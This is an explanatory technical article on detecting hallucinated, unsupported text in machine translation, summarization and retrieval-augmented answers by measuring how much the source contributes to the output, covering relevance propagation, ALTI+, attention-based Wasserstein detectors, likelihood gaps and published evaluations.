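# Measuring reliance on the source to detect unsupported text in translation, summarization, retrieval-augmented answers and agent tool use

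## What is unsupported generation, and why might reliance on the source reveal it?

Unsupported generation occurs when a language model produces text that its source does not support. The source is whatever the output should be based on: the sentence to translate, the document to summarize, the passages a search component retrieved for a question, or the data a software tool returned to an AI agent. Much of the research literature calls this text *hallucination*. It is often fluent, so a reader who does not check it against the source has little reason to doubt it.

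Most checks compare the finished text with the source. Another approach, from machine translation, measures how much the source influenced the output during generation. It treats a low value of this measure, called the *source contribution*, as a warning sign.

### Two influences on every word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the model starts again with the text one token longer. Two texts shape these probabilities. One is the source. The other is the *target prefix*, i.e. the part of the output that already exists. For the t-th token the model computes

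P(y_t | x_1, …, x_S, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where the x's are the source tokens and the y's before position t are the prefix. Suppose a model is translating a German complaint about ticket prices and has so far written "The tickets are too". The prefix alone makes an adjective likely. Only the German sentence can settle that the adjective is "expensive" and not "small".

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to a source and to a prefix. They also store a great deal of information about the world. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights, without reading it in the source. For example, most models can name the capital of Germany without a document. Bad training data also affects the weights. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 mismatched sentence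 pairs to a training set of 160,000 German and English pairs. In one version, 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times each, every time paired with a different, unrelated German sentence. The resulting model translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's comment on a victory.

As a text grows, the source influences each new token less and the prefix influences it more. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) found this in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, where they divided the influence on each token of an English–French model between the two, so that the shares add up to 1. The first token depends on the source alone, since there is no prefix yet. They expected the source's share to fall after that, because a longer prefix leaves less uncertainty about which source words to use and makes it more important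 to keep the sentence fluent. According to *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024), the prefix's share also grows in translation by large language models. Whether a source contribution is low therefore depends on what is normal at that point in a text.

### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. For example, one of their news articles covers the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London but never gives the year of the election. A model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both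 correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article does not support that date.

True additions of this kind were uncommon in 2020, when more than 90% of the material that the summarizers added from outside the document was wrong. But the pretrained models in the comparison had the highest share of true additions, so true additions have probably become more common since.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens*, give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the question is where the Games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but unsupported, while "Mars" is supported but false. A method that looks only at the source will not flag a sentence faithfully based on a wrong passage, as Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*.

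### Kinds of hallucination

Summarization research classifies hallucinations by how they relate to the source document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither confirms it nor rules it out. In one of the survey's examples, the source article says that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The article also says that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. If a summary adds that China is already running such trials, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the article confirms or refutes it.

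The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. Bang and colleagues reserve it for text that is inconsistent with a model's training data. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), differences in scores across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions. The older sense is the useful one for a method that measures reliance on a source, because it is defined only in relation to the source.

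Translation researchers classify hallucinations by how detached the output is from the source sentence. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators annotate 3,415 outputs of a German–English model, most of them selected because a detector had ranked them as suspicious. The translators found 294 hallucinations.

Of these, 118 were *fully detached*, meaning that they were fluent but the source supported none of their content. For example, a German sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

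In a *partial* hallucination, the source supports only some of the content. Guerreiro and colleagues call the severe form "strongly detached" and counted 90 cases. In one, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Only the city comes from the original. The remaining 86 were *oscillatory*, meaning that the output contains erroneous repetitions, e.g. "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." *Fact over Fiction* (2026) still uses the fully and strongly detached categories for translation from Sinhala into English.

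Partial hallucinations can also be very small. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied the output of large language models at a commercial translation provider and found cases where only a couple of words were unsupported. In one example, an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" names no country, but the Dutch translation attributes the program to North Korea. Vasileva and Sim rate these additions as the hardest kind to detect.

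Guerreiro and colleagues do not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, however serious the consequences, because it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source.

### The hypothesis and where it can break

Low source contribution may be a sign of these errors. If a model wrote a stretch of text without drawing on the source, the text came from the prefix and the model's weights, so the source's share in it should be small.

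Early evidence came from experiments that disturbed the prefix of a translation. Voita and colleagues gave their translation model the openings of unrelated French sentences as prefixes, and even a single unrelated token reduced the source's share of influence on the output at every later position. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar experiment with ALTI+, a method that tracks layer by layer how much each input token contributes to each output token. When the disturbed prefix changed the translation beyond recognition, the model made little use of the source.

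Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, named the idea the Low Source Contribution Hypothesis and then reported evidence against it. They damaged the source instead of the prefix, with misspellings, stray capitals or an extra word at the start. They then compared 2,200 hallucinated English–Chinese translations with the same model's translations of the undamaged sentences. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hallucinations differed more clearly in how that contribution was distributed, since a few source tokens supplied most of it and the distribution hardly changed from one output token to the next.

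These results need not conflict. Both experiments that favored the hypothesis introduced the fault in the prefix, and a strange prefix may well make the model rely more on it. Xu and colleagues introduced the fault in the source. Neither method establishes what happens when a model hallucinates on an ordinary sentence.

Inferring support from source contribution also leaves a logical gap, because contribution describes how an output was produced, while support describes how its content compares with the source. Either can be high or low regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

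| | Supported content | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| High source contribution | A document names Berlin as the capital of Germany, and the model takes its answer from there | An article dates the Ebola vaccine's approval to 2019, and the summary, built from the article, gives 2021 |
| Low source contribution | The same document is present, but the answer "Berlin" comes from the weights | A German sentence about rooms and a view becomes a remark about friendly staff |

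The hypothesis fits the Berlin answer that draws on the document, and it fits the friendly staff. The other two cells break it.

The answer from memory is correct and the document supports it, but a detector that looks for low contribution from the source will still flag it. The Berlin example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of answering from retrieved passages. In the example, the model already has the answer and then cites a document that happens to agree. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge tried to measure how often this occurs. They took answers whose key value, such as a date, also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original value cannot have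 taken it from the passages. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide.

The rate at which a model answers from memory depends on how far the false value in the passage is from the true one. One model with about 7 billion parameters kept to its memory in 4.6% of cases when the date was off by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. The test detects only claims where memory overrides a passage that contradicts it. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory mostly agree and both may contribute to the answer, so the share of correct answers with a low source contribution could be quite different from these rates.

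A citation does not show whether a model took its answer from the source or from memory. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about the actor. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the model's cited claims had citations that moved to the passage with the pasted words. Citations can therefore depend on surface wording, though this result does not show that the answers came from memory.

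Misreporting the source creates the opposite problem, because an unsupported statement can pass as well grounded. A summary that gives the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine may still take the vaccine, the approval and the rest of the sentence from the article. Nobody has measured the article's contribution in this example, but a high value would not be surprising. Bouke describes a related case, in which an unsupported sentence escapes detection because it is on the same topic as the passages. Removing the passages also removes the topic, which makes the sentence less probable even though the passages don't support it.

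The hypothesis is most likely to hold in translation, for two reasons. A model can hardly translate a sentence correctly without reading it, whereas it can often answer a factual question without the passage. The translation studies also leave misread names and dates out of their definition of hallucination, so the hallucinations they count are mostly text detached from the source. The wider definition, used for summaries and answers, includes misreadings.

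### How to score a detector

To find out how well low contribution predicts missing support, researchers take outputs that people have labeled as supported or unsupported and check how well the number separates them. Consider ten outputs with invented values:

| Label | Source contribution of each output |
|---|---|
| Unsupported (4) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Supported (6) | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 |

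If the detector flags everything below 0.60, it flags five outputs, three unsupported and two supported. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are unsupported, here 3/5 or 60%. *Recall* is the share of unsupported outputs that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 75%. A flag on a supported output is a *false positive*, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of supported outputs that are flagged, here 2/6 or 33%. The supported output at 0.40 might be an answer from memory, and the unsupported output at 0.70, which the detector misses, might be a misread date. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes both false positives but reduces recall to 50%.

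*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random unsupported output looks more suspicious (here, has a lower source contribution) than a random supported one. The ten outputs form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The unsupported outputs at 0.20 and 0.30 are below all six supported ones, the one at 0.45 is below five, and the one at 0.70 is below three. So 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is about 0.83. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because AUC compares one output of each kind at a time, it stays the same when unsupported outputs become rarer, while precision falls.

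## How is the contribution of a source computed?

The source contributions in the last example were made up. In practice, researchers compute them with four families of methods. The first two are *attribution methods*, which divide the influence on a prediction among the input tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the prediction back to the input tokens, while ALTI+ follows the input tokens forward through the model. The third family uses only the model's attention weights, and the fourth removes the source and measures how much less probable the text becomes.

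### Inside a translation model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The classic translation model has two such stacks. The *encoder* processes the source sentence and outputs one vector per source token, and the *decoder* writes the translation.

Vectors at different positions exchange information through *attention*. To update one position, a layer assigns weights that add up to 1 to all the positions it can draw on. It multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices, scales the result by that position's weight, and adds up the scaled vectors. Several units called *heads* do this in parallel. In the decoder, *self-attention* draws on the target prefix and *cross-attention* draws on the encoder's output, so the source enters the decoder only through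 cross-attention.

After each attention step, a *residual connection* adds the old vector back to the new one, and *layer normalization* rescales the sum. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the decoder converts its final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector mixes information from the source and the prefix, and the methods below differ in how they separate the two contributions.

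### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation comes from image recognition, and Voita and colleagues adapted it to translation models. It treats the logit of the model's top choice as a fixed amount of *relevance* and hands this amount down from layer to layer until it reaches the input tokens. The total never changes on the way:

f = Σ_i R_i^(L) = … = Σ_i R_i^(1),

where f is the logit and R_i^(l) is the relevance of neuron i (one number in a vector) in layer l. This is the *conservation principle*. It holds because each neuron j splits its relevance completely among the neurons that feed into it.

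The αβ-rule determines how large each part is. Suppose that input i adds z_ij to the value of neuron j, where z_ij is the input's value times a learned weight. Leaving out constant terms, the input receives

R_{i←j} = R_j · ( α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ), with α + β = 1.

The plus sign keeps only positive amounts and the minus sign only negative ones. Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.8 and three inputs that add 3, 1 and −2 to its value. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive inputs count, so they receive 0.6 and 0.2 and the third receives nothing. With α = β = ½, the three receive 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the input that lowered the neuron's value gets the largest share. Voita and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 because they had looked at maps of the contributions under the equal setting and found the patterns unreasonable. The shares therefore depend partly on a convention,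 which was chosen by visual judgment.

Softmax, layer normalization and residual connections do not have the simple weighted-sum form that this rule needs. For these operations the method uses a linear approximation. If g is the operation and n the number of its inputs, input i counts as adding

z_i = g(0)/n + (∂g/∂x_i) · x_i,

so that each input gets an equal part of the constant term plus its own slope times its own value. The αβ-rule then applies as before.

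In a translation model, relevance first travels down the decoder. At every decoder layer some of it leaks through cross-attention into the encoder, and from there it travels down to the source tokens. What does not leak ends up on the prefix. Adding up the relevance within each token's vector, and scaling the total to 1, gives for the t-th output token

R_t(source) = Σ_i R_t(x_i), R_t(prefix) = Σ_{j<t} R_t(y_j), R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1.

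The result is a share of a total, unlike most importance scores. A gradient, for example, measures how sensitive the output is to a token, but the gradients of all tokens do not add up to a meaningful total.

Voita and colleagues used these shares to study general patterns, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. Two of the patterns affect where to set an alarm threshold. The source's share drops sharply at the last token, which marks the end of the sentence. The share is also generally higher in models trained on more data, in a comparison of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, so a value that is suspiciously low for one model may be normal for another.

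### ALTI+

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) for encoder-only models. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* extends it to models with a decoder under the name ALTI+.

The method begins by rewriting each attention block, meaning the attention step together with its residual connection and layer normalization. Once the attention weights and the normalization factor are known, the block only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and adds them up. Its output at position i is therefore a sum with one term per input:

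ỹ_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constant terms.

The *transformed vector* T_i(x_j) is what input j adds to the sum. A cross-attention block has one transformed vector for each source token and one for the residual connection, which carries the decoder's information from the prefix.

ALTI+ then measures how close each transformed vector lies to the output. It uses the Manhattan distance, written ‖·‖₁, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, number by number:

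d_j = ‖ỹ_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

c_j = max(0, ‖ỹ_i‖₁ − d_j) / Σ_k max(0, ‖ỹ_i‖₁ − d_k)

The closer the vector, the larger its contribution c_j. Consider a block whose output has norm 10 (its distance from zero), with two source tokens and the prefix as inputs:

| Input | Distance to output | 10 − distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source token | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Second source token | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
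| Prefix | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The source contributes 0.9 in this block. An input at a distance of more than 10 would get zero.

An earlier method used the length of the transformed vector instead of its distance to the output. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for using distance. First, transformed vectors point in very different directions, and length ignores direction. A long vector pointing away from the output would get a large share by length but zero by distance. Second, a few positions in the vectors hold unusually large numbers, which dominate the ordinary (Euclidean) length because it squares every number.

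The next step combines the layers. The contributions within one layer form a matrix C, and multiplying the matrices gives the contribution of each input token to the final vectors:

R = C^L · C^(L−1) · … · C^1.

The product adds up all the paths by which information can travel from an input token to an output position. *Attention rollout*, an older technique, multiplies attention weights in the same way but assumes that half of every vector comes through the residual connection, whereas ALTI measures that share.

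In the decoder, prefix vectors that enter a layer already contain some of the source, because lower layers have mixed it in. ALTI+ counts that part as source contribution. If half of the content of the prefix vectors in the worked example comes from the source, the source's total rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. This effect accumulates with depth, so in a six-layer decoder where each layer takes only a fifth of its input directly from the source, the final share is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74. The dependence on depth is another reason not to compare raw values between models.

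To get one number for a whole translation, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, add up the contributions of all source tokens to each output token and average over the T output tokens:

source contribution = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_i R_t(x_i).

Dale and colleagues preferred ALTI+ to relevance propagation because it takes less computation. Averaging the source contribution over all tokens can hide a short unsupported stretch. If eight tokens of a translation have a source contribution of 0.7 and two have 0.3, the translation scores 0.62, the same as one in which every token has 0.62. Dale and colleagues suspect that this is why the measure works best on fully detached hallucinations.

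Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) therefore also score single words in *HalOmi*, a set of annotated translations in 18 language directions. They score each word by the source's total contribution to it or by the largest contribution of any one source token. They also compute how much each source token contributed to the whole translation. If a source token contributed little, the translation may have left it out.

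ALTI+ omits the feed-forward networks and the final softmax. Its contributions describe what shaped the decoder's last vector, but do not explain why the model chose one word over another. After "The tickets are too", the contributions at the next position are the same whether the model picks "expensive" or "small". Relevance propagation, by contrast, starts from a particular word, the model's top choice.

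Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence fell, then keeping only those tokens and measuring how much confidence remained. ALTI did better than the gradient-based methods and attention rollout in every combination of three models and four datasets. These were encoder models that classified texts or checked grammatical agreement, so the result does not directly cover translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* compares ALTI+ contributions with human judgments of which source word matches which translated word in 508 sentence pairs. The error rate was 38.8%, against 47.7% for raw attention weights. But a model need not rely on the same words that a human would match. Both tests also examine which tokens matter most, so neither can confirm that a total source share of 0.6, for example,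 is correct.

### Large language models

Most large language models have no encoder, so self-attention covers a single sequence containing the instructions, any worked examples, the source and the output so far. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* shows that ALTI still works for these models, with one change in how contributions are counted.

Each layer now has a single contribution matrix over all S prompt tokens and T output tokens, in which no position can draw on later ones. We multiply these matrices across layers as before, keep the rows for the output tokens, add up the contributions within each part of the prompt, and average over the output tokens. In the paper's illustration, which uses invented numbers, the prompt contains two example translations and a sentence to translate. The first example contributes 0.30, the second 0.14 and the source sentence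 0.35, which leaves 0.21 for the target prefix. The parts could also be a question and the passages retrieved for it.

The source's share of the contribution means something different when the prompt also contains instructions and examples. In a classic translation model, the total is split only between the source and the prefix. Here, the instructions and examples also account for part of it, so a longer prompt can lower the source's share even if the translation is just as faithful.

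The calculation can also take a lot of memory, since it needs a transformed vector for every pair of positions. A sequence of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 7 billion parameters, so a program that holds all the vectors at once must store up to about 4 billion numbers per layer. The researchers had to leave out samples with long prompts for models of that size.

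### Measures based on attention

A translation model already computes cross-attention weights as it translates, so using them takes the least extra computation. They cannot directly give the source's share, because they cover only the source tokens and always add up to 1, even when the decoder makes almost no use of the source. Attention measures are therefore based on how the weight is distributed among the source tokens. Several early studies had noticed that in hallucinated translations most of the weight fell on a few uninformative tokens, such as the full stop or the end-of-sentence token.

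Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a score in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*. They average the cross-attention weights in the decoder's last layer over all heads and output tokens to get a single distribution π over the source tokens. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between π and a reference distribution, i.e. the lowest total transport cost of turning one into the other by moving probability from token to token.

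Their first detector, Wass-to-Unif, uses the uniform distribution as the reference, and moving probability costs the same however far it goes. With n source tokens, the distance is then

½ · Σ_i |π_i − 1/n|.

If four source tokens receive 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 of the attention, the distance from uniform attention (0.25 each) is ½ · (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.55) = 0.55. If they receive 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the distance is 0.05. A high distance is a warning sign that the generated text may be unsupported.

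Evenly spread attention is normal, even though a translator should concentrate on the relevant word, because the attention is averaged over output tokens. A decoder that focuses sharply on a different source word at every step has an even average. If it returns to the same token at every step, the average is lopsided. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) confirmed this on the same German–English translations. Attention moved less from one output token to the next in hallucinations than in correct translations (0.082 against 0.124, on a scale that accounts for the distance between positions).

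Some correct translations also have uneven attention, so Guerreiro and colleagues' second detector, Wass-to-Data, replaces the uniform reference with real examples. These are attention distributions from translations that an automatic quality metric rated as good, restricted to those of similar length. Here, moving probability between positions adds more to the distance when the positions are farther apart. The score is the average distance to the k most similar examples, so a translation looks suspicious only if its attention resembles none of the examples. A third version, Wass-Combo, uses Wass-to-Unif when that score is extremely high and Wass-to-Data otherwise.

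In models without an encoder, total attention to the source is not fixed at 1, so it can be summed to measure the source's contribution. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the passages behind an answer, starts from a baseline of this kind. The baseline averages the attention from the output tokens to a context token over all heads and layers, and uses the average as that token's contribution.

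### Attention weight and influence

That reading assumes that a token with a high attention weight has a large influence. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a layer multiplies the weight by a transformed vector, whose size matters as much. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a token with a weight of 1.0 and a vector of length 1. Some later detectors correct for this. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares raw attention weights with weights multiplied by vector length. Even the corrected weights describe only one component of a layer, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a measure for the whole encoder layer.

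In translation models, attention weights differ systematically from how much each source token influences the output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that cross-attention relies mainly on uninformative source tokens, and that models use these tokens to regulate how much the source and the prefix contribute. The vectors of the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token have a length of almost zero. Since the weights must add up to 1, a decoder can ignore the source by putting its attention on these tokens, which contribute almost nothing. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* supports this account with ALTI+. In almost every layer, the more attention the end-of-sentence token received, the more of the output came through the residual connection, and hence from the prefix.

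High attention to this source token is thus a sign that the source is contributing little. This plausibly explains how the Wasserstein detectors work, but it also limits them. A correct translation contains many words that depend mostly on the prefix, such as particles and word endings, and the model also attends heavily to this token when generating those.

Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. In recurrent networks, an older type of language model, attention weights largely failed both tests. On short movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Jain and Wallace moved the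 attention in one negative review from the word "waste" to "was", the prediction stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time, independently of the network that computes them. With a review of 179 tokens and a single yes-or-no output, it is unsurprising that some other set of weights gives the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore claim only that the actual weights are one possible explanation among several. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, then used the weights to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation. On long movie reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.700 with the alternative weights and 0.863 with equal weights,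 so the original weights did carry information about which words matter. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) takes a middle position for transformers. Different attention matrices can produce the same output, but subtracting the part that has no effect leaves a unique remainder.

More recent evidence comes from Dangal and Shakya (2026), who raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in four language models (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*). Predictions did not improve in two models, may have become worse in a third, and changed in mixed ways that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. The experiment was limited to small models, and they verified the increase only over short distances but measured its effects over longer ones. Function words also carry little content, so more attention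 to a name or a date might well have had an effect.

Attention can still be used to detect unsupported output even if it doesn't explain the output, as long as it looks different when the output is unsupported and this difference holds across models. The second condition is less reliable. In *HalOmi*, where the translations came from a multilingual model, an attention-based detector performed close to chance. Dale and colleagues suggest that a likely lesson is not to confuse attention with attribution.

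### Removing the source

The fourth approach treats the model as a closed box. It takes a finished text and asks how probable the text is with the source present and how probable without it. The *likelihood gap*, in the form that Bouke uses for single sentences, is

gap(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ_t [ log P(y_t | y_{<t}, source) − log P(y_t | y_{<t}) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the sentence and y_{<t} is everything written before token t. The first half of the formula is the *sequence log-probability*, a common measure of a model's confidence in a text. The gap subtracts the confidence that would exist anyway.

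| | Mean log-probability with the source | Without the source | Likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 |
| Sentence B | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |

The source makes each token of sentence A about 12 times (e^2.5) as probable on average, but each token of sentence B only 1.2 times as probable. A detector flags B because its text is nearly as likely without the source.

The model that supplies the probabilities, the *scorer*, need not be the model that wrote the text. None of Bouke's six scorers had written the answers they scored. Using a separate scorer makes the method usable when the writing model's internals are inaccessible. However, the result then measures how much the source helps the scorer predict the text, which is only indirect evidence of how the writing model produced it.

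A log-probability cannot rise above 0, so the gap cannot exceed the distance from 0 to the log-probability without the source. If a scorer already gives the answer "Berlin" a log-probability of −0.2 without any document, the gap is at most 0.2, however clearly the document names Berlin. Sentence B has the same gap for a different reason. Parametric knowledge therefore lowers the gap for supported text. A better scorer would not avoid this, and a more knowledgeable one would probably make it worse.

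Both passes keep the target prefix, so the gap can also miss source support for words the answer repeats. Suppose an answer takes an unusual surname from the source and uses it three times. The gap is large at the first mention. By the third, the scorer can copy the name from the prefix, so the gap nearly vanishes even though the source supports every mention.

Unlike a share, the gap can be negative. This happens when the source makes a text less probable, for example by contradicting it. A variant uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the scorer's full probability distributions over the next token, instead of only the probability of the token in the text. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. It also reflects changes in the probabilities of other tokens, but it does not show whether the source made the token in the text more or less likely.

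Besides taking away information, removing the source shortens the context, moves later tokens to new positions, and may break the formatting. Bouke therefore treats the gap as a graded signal, not as a test of strict independence. The change is drastic for translation models, which rarely if ever see an empty source in training. Dale and colleagues nevertheless use the same subtraction for single words in *HalOmi*.

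Before either study, researchers had used similar contrasts to score whole summaries, dialogue responses and answers. An early method for translation compared the decoder's predictions with those of a second decoder trained without access to the source. Voita and colleagues objected that the second decoder may make similar predictions even when the first does use the source. The same objection applies to the likelihood gap, because it measures whether the model needed the source, and a model can use a source without needing it.

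### Comparing the four families

| Method | What it requires | Cost | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Weights and all intermediate values | A full backward trace for each output token | Share of the top choice's logit that traces back to the source |
| ALTI and ALTI+ | Weights and all intermediate values | One run plus the decomposition; memory grows with the square of the text length | Share of the final vectors that comes from the source |
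| Wasserstein measures | Cross-attention maps; for Wass-to-Data also a collection of good translations | Almost nothing beyond the translation itself | How unusual the spread of attention over the source is |
| Likelihood gap | Token probabilities from any scorer | Two scoring runs, no new text | How much the source raises the probability of the text |

The attention row applies only when the attention weights are available. Fast implementations of attention never store these weights in full, so *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) had to run all ten models with the slower "eager" implementation.

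The four numbers measure different things, so they can disagree about the same output and all be correct. The most important cause of disagreement is parametric knowledge. Attribution methods divide all influence among the input tokens and assign none to the model's weights. When a model answers "Berlin" from memory, ALTI still distributes a total of 1 over the prompt and the prefix. If much of that falls on the document, the output looks well grounded even though the likelihood gap is close to zero.

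The methods can also disagree in the opposite direction when the output misreads a fact in the source. In the summary with the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine, ALTI may well give the source a high contribution at the year, because it measures how much the source shaped the vector, not whether the source made the next word more or less likely. But a scorer given the article should assign 2019 a higher probability, so "2021" may be less probable with the source than without it, which would make the gap negative.

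Different attention measures can give conflicting results. Guerreiro and colleagues average attention over the output tokens before measuring its concentration, which can make it look evenly spread when it is very uneven at each step. Results also depend on the layer. Onyshchuk and colleagues found that concentrated attention was evidence of fully detached hallucinations in every decoder layer, but in the last layer it was weak evidence against partial ones.

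Position in the sentence also affects the scores. *HalOmi* reports that log-probability tends to flag words at the beginning of a sentence, while ALTI tends to flag words at the end. The first words are usually the hardest to predict, and the source's share declines as the prefix grows, so each method probably flags some of this normal variation as a fault. Their errors therefore differ, and a simple classifier that combined them detected hallucinated words noticeably better than either method alone.

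## Does low source contribution detect hallucinated translations?

In the first translation models researchers tested, low source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations very well. It was much worse at detecting partial and repetitive ones, and in one experiment the source contributed slightly more to hallucinations than to correct translations.

### Provoked hallucinations

Hallucinations are rare in ordinary translation, so the first studies provoked them. Voita and colleagues gave a model the openings of unrelated sentences, which reduced the source's share, and tested whether the model's training explains this effect. A translation model normally learns by predicting the next word of a correct translation, so its prefix never contains a mistake during training, but in use the prefix is the model's own output and may be wrong. Researchers suspected that this mismatch, known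 as *exposure bias*, makes models rely too much on the prefix.

Voita and colleagues compared an ordinary model with models trained in other ways. In *minimum risk training*, the model learns from complete translations it generates itself, so it gets used to imperfect prefixes. In *word dropout*, random words replace 10% of the tokens. After an unrelated prefix, the model with minimum risk training had the highest source contribution. Word dropout in the target text also raised source contribution, while word dropout in the source text lowered it. Earlier work had found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, which is indirect evidence that low source contribution is linked to hallucination. Voita and colleagues did not check whether the translations in their own experiments were hallucinated.

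*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* added such a check. It inserted the marker for an unknown word into the prefix of a German–English model and compared the translations with and without it, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A translation produced with the marker counted as a hallucination if it scored at most 3 and the translation without the marker scored at least 20. ALTI+ showed a low source contribution in these cases.

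Since both experiments tampered with the prefix, a fairer test needs hallucinations that a model produces on ordinary input.

### A corpus of natural hallucinations

The German–English corpus of Guerreiro and colleagues made this test possible. They trained a small translation model (77 million parameters) on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. After removing badly matched pairs, they had about 1.3 million translations to search for hallucinations.

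They ran ten detectors over this collection. For each detector, they took the 250 most suspicious translations and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 5,000. Two professional translators labeled the resulting 3,415 translations. Even in this selection of suspicious cases, 60% were correct.

Both translators labeled the same 400 translations to measure their agreement. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.86 for oscillatory ones, but only 0.45 for strongly detached ones. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes on these partial hallucinations may therefore be cases where people would also disagree.

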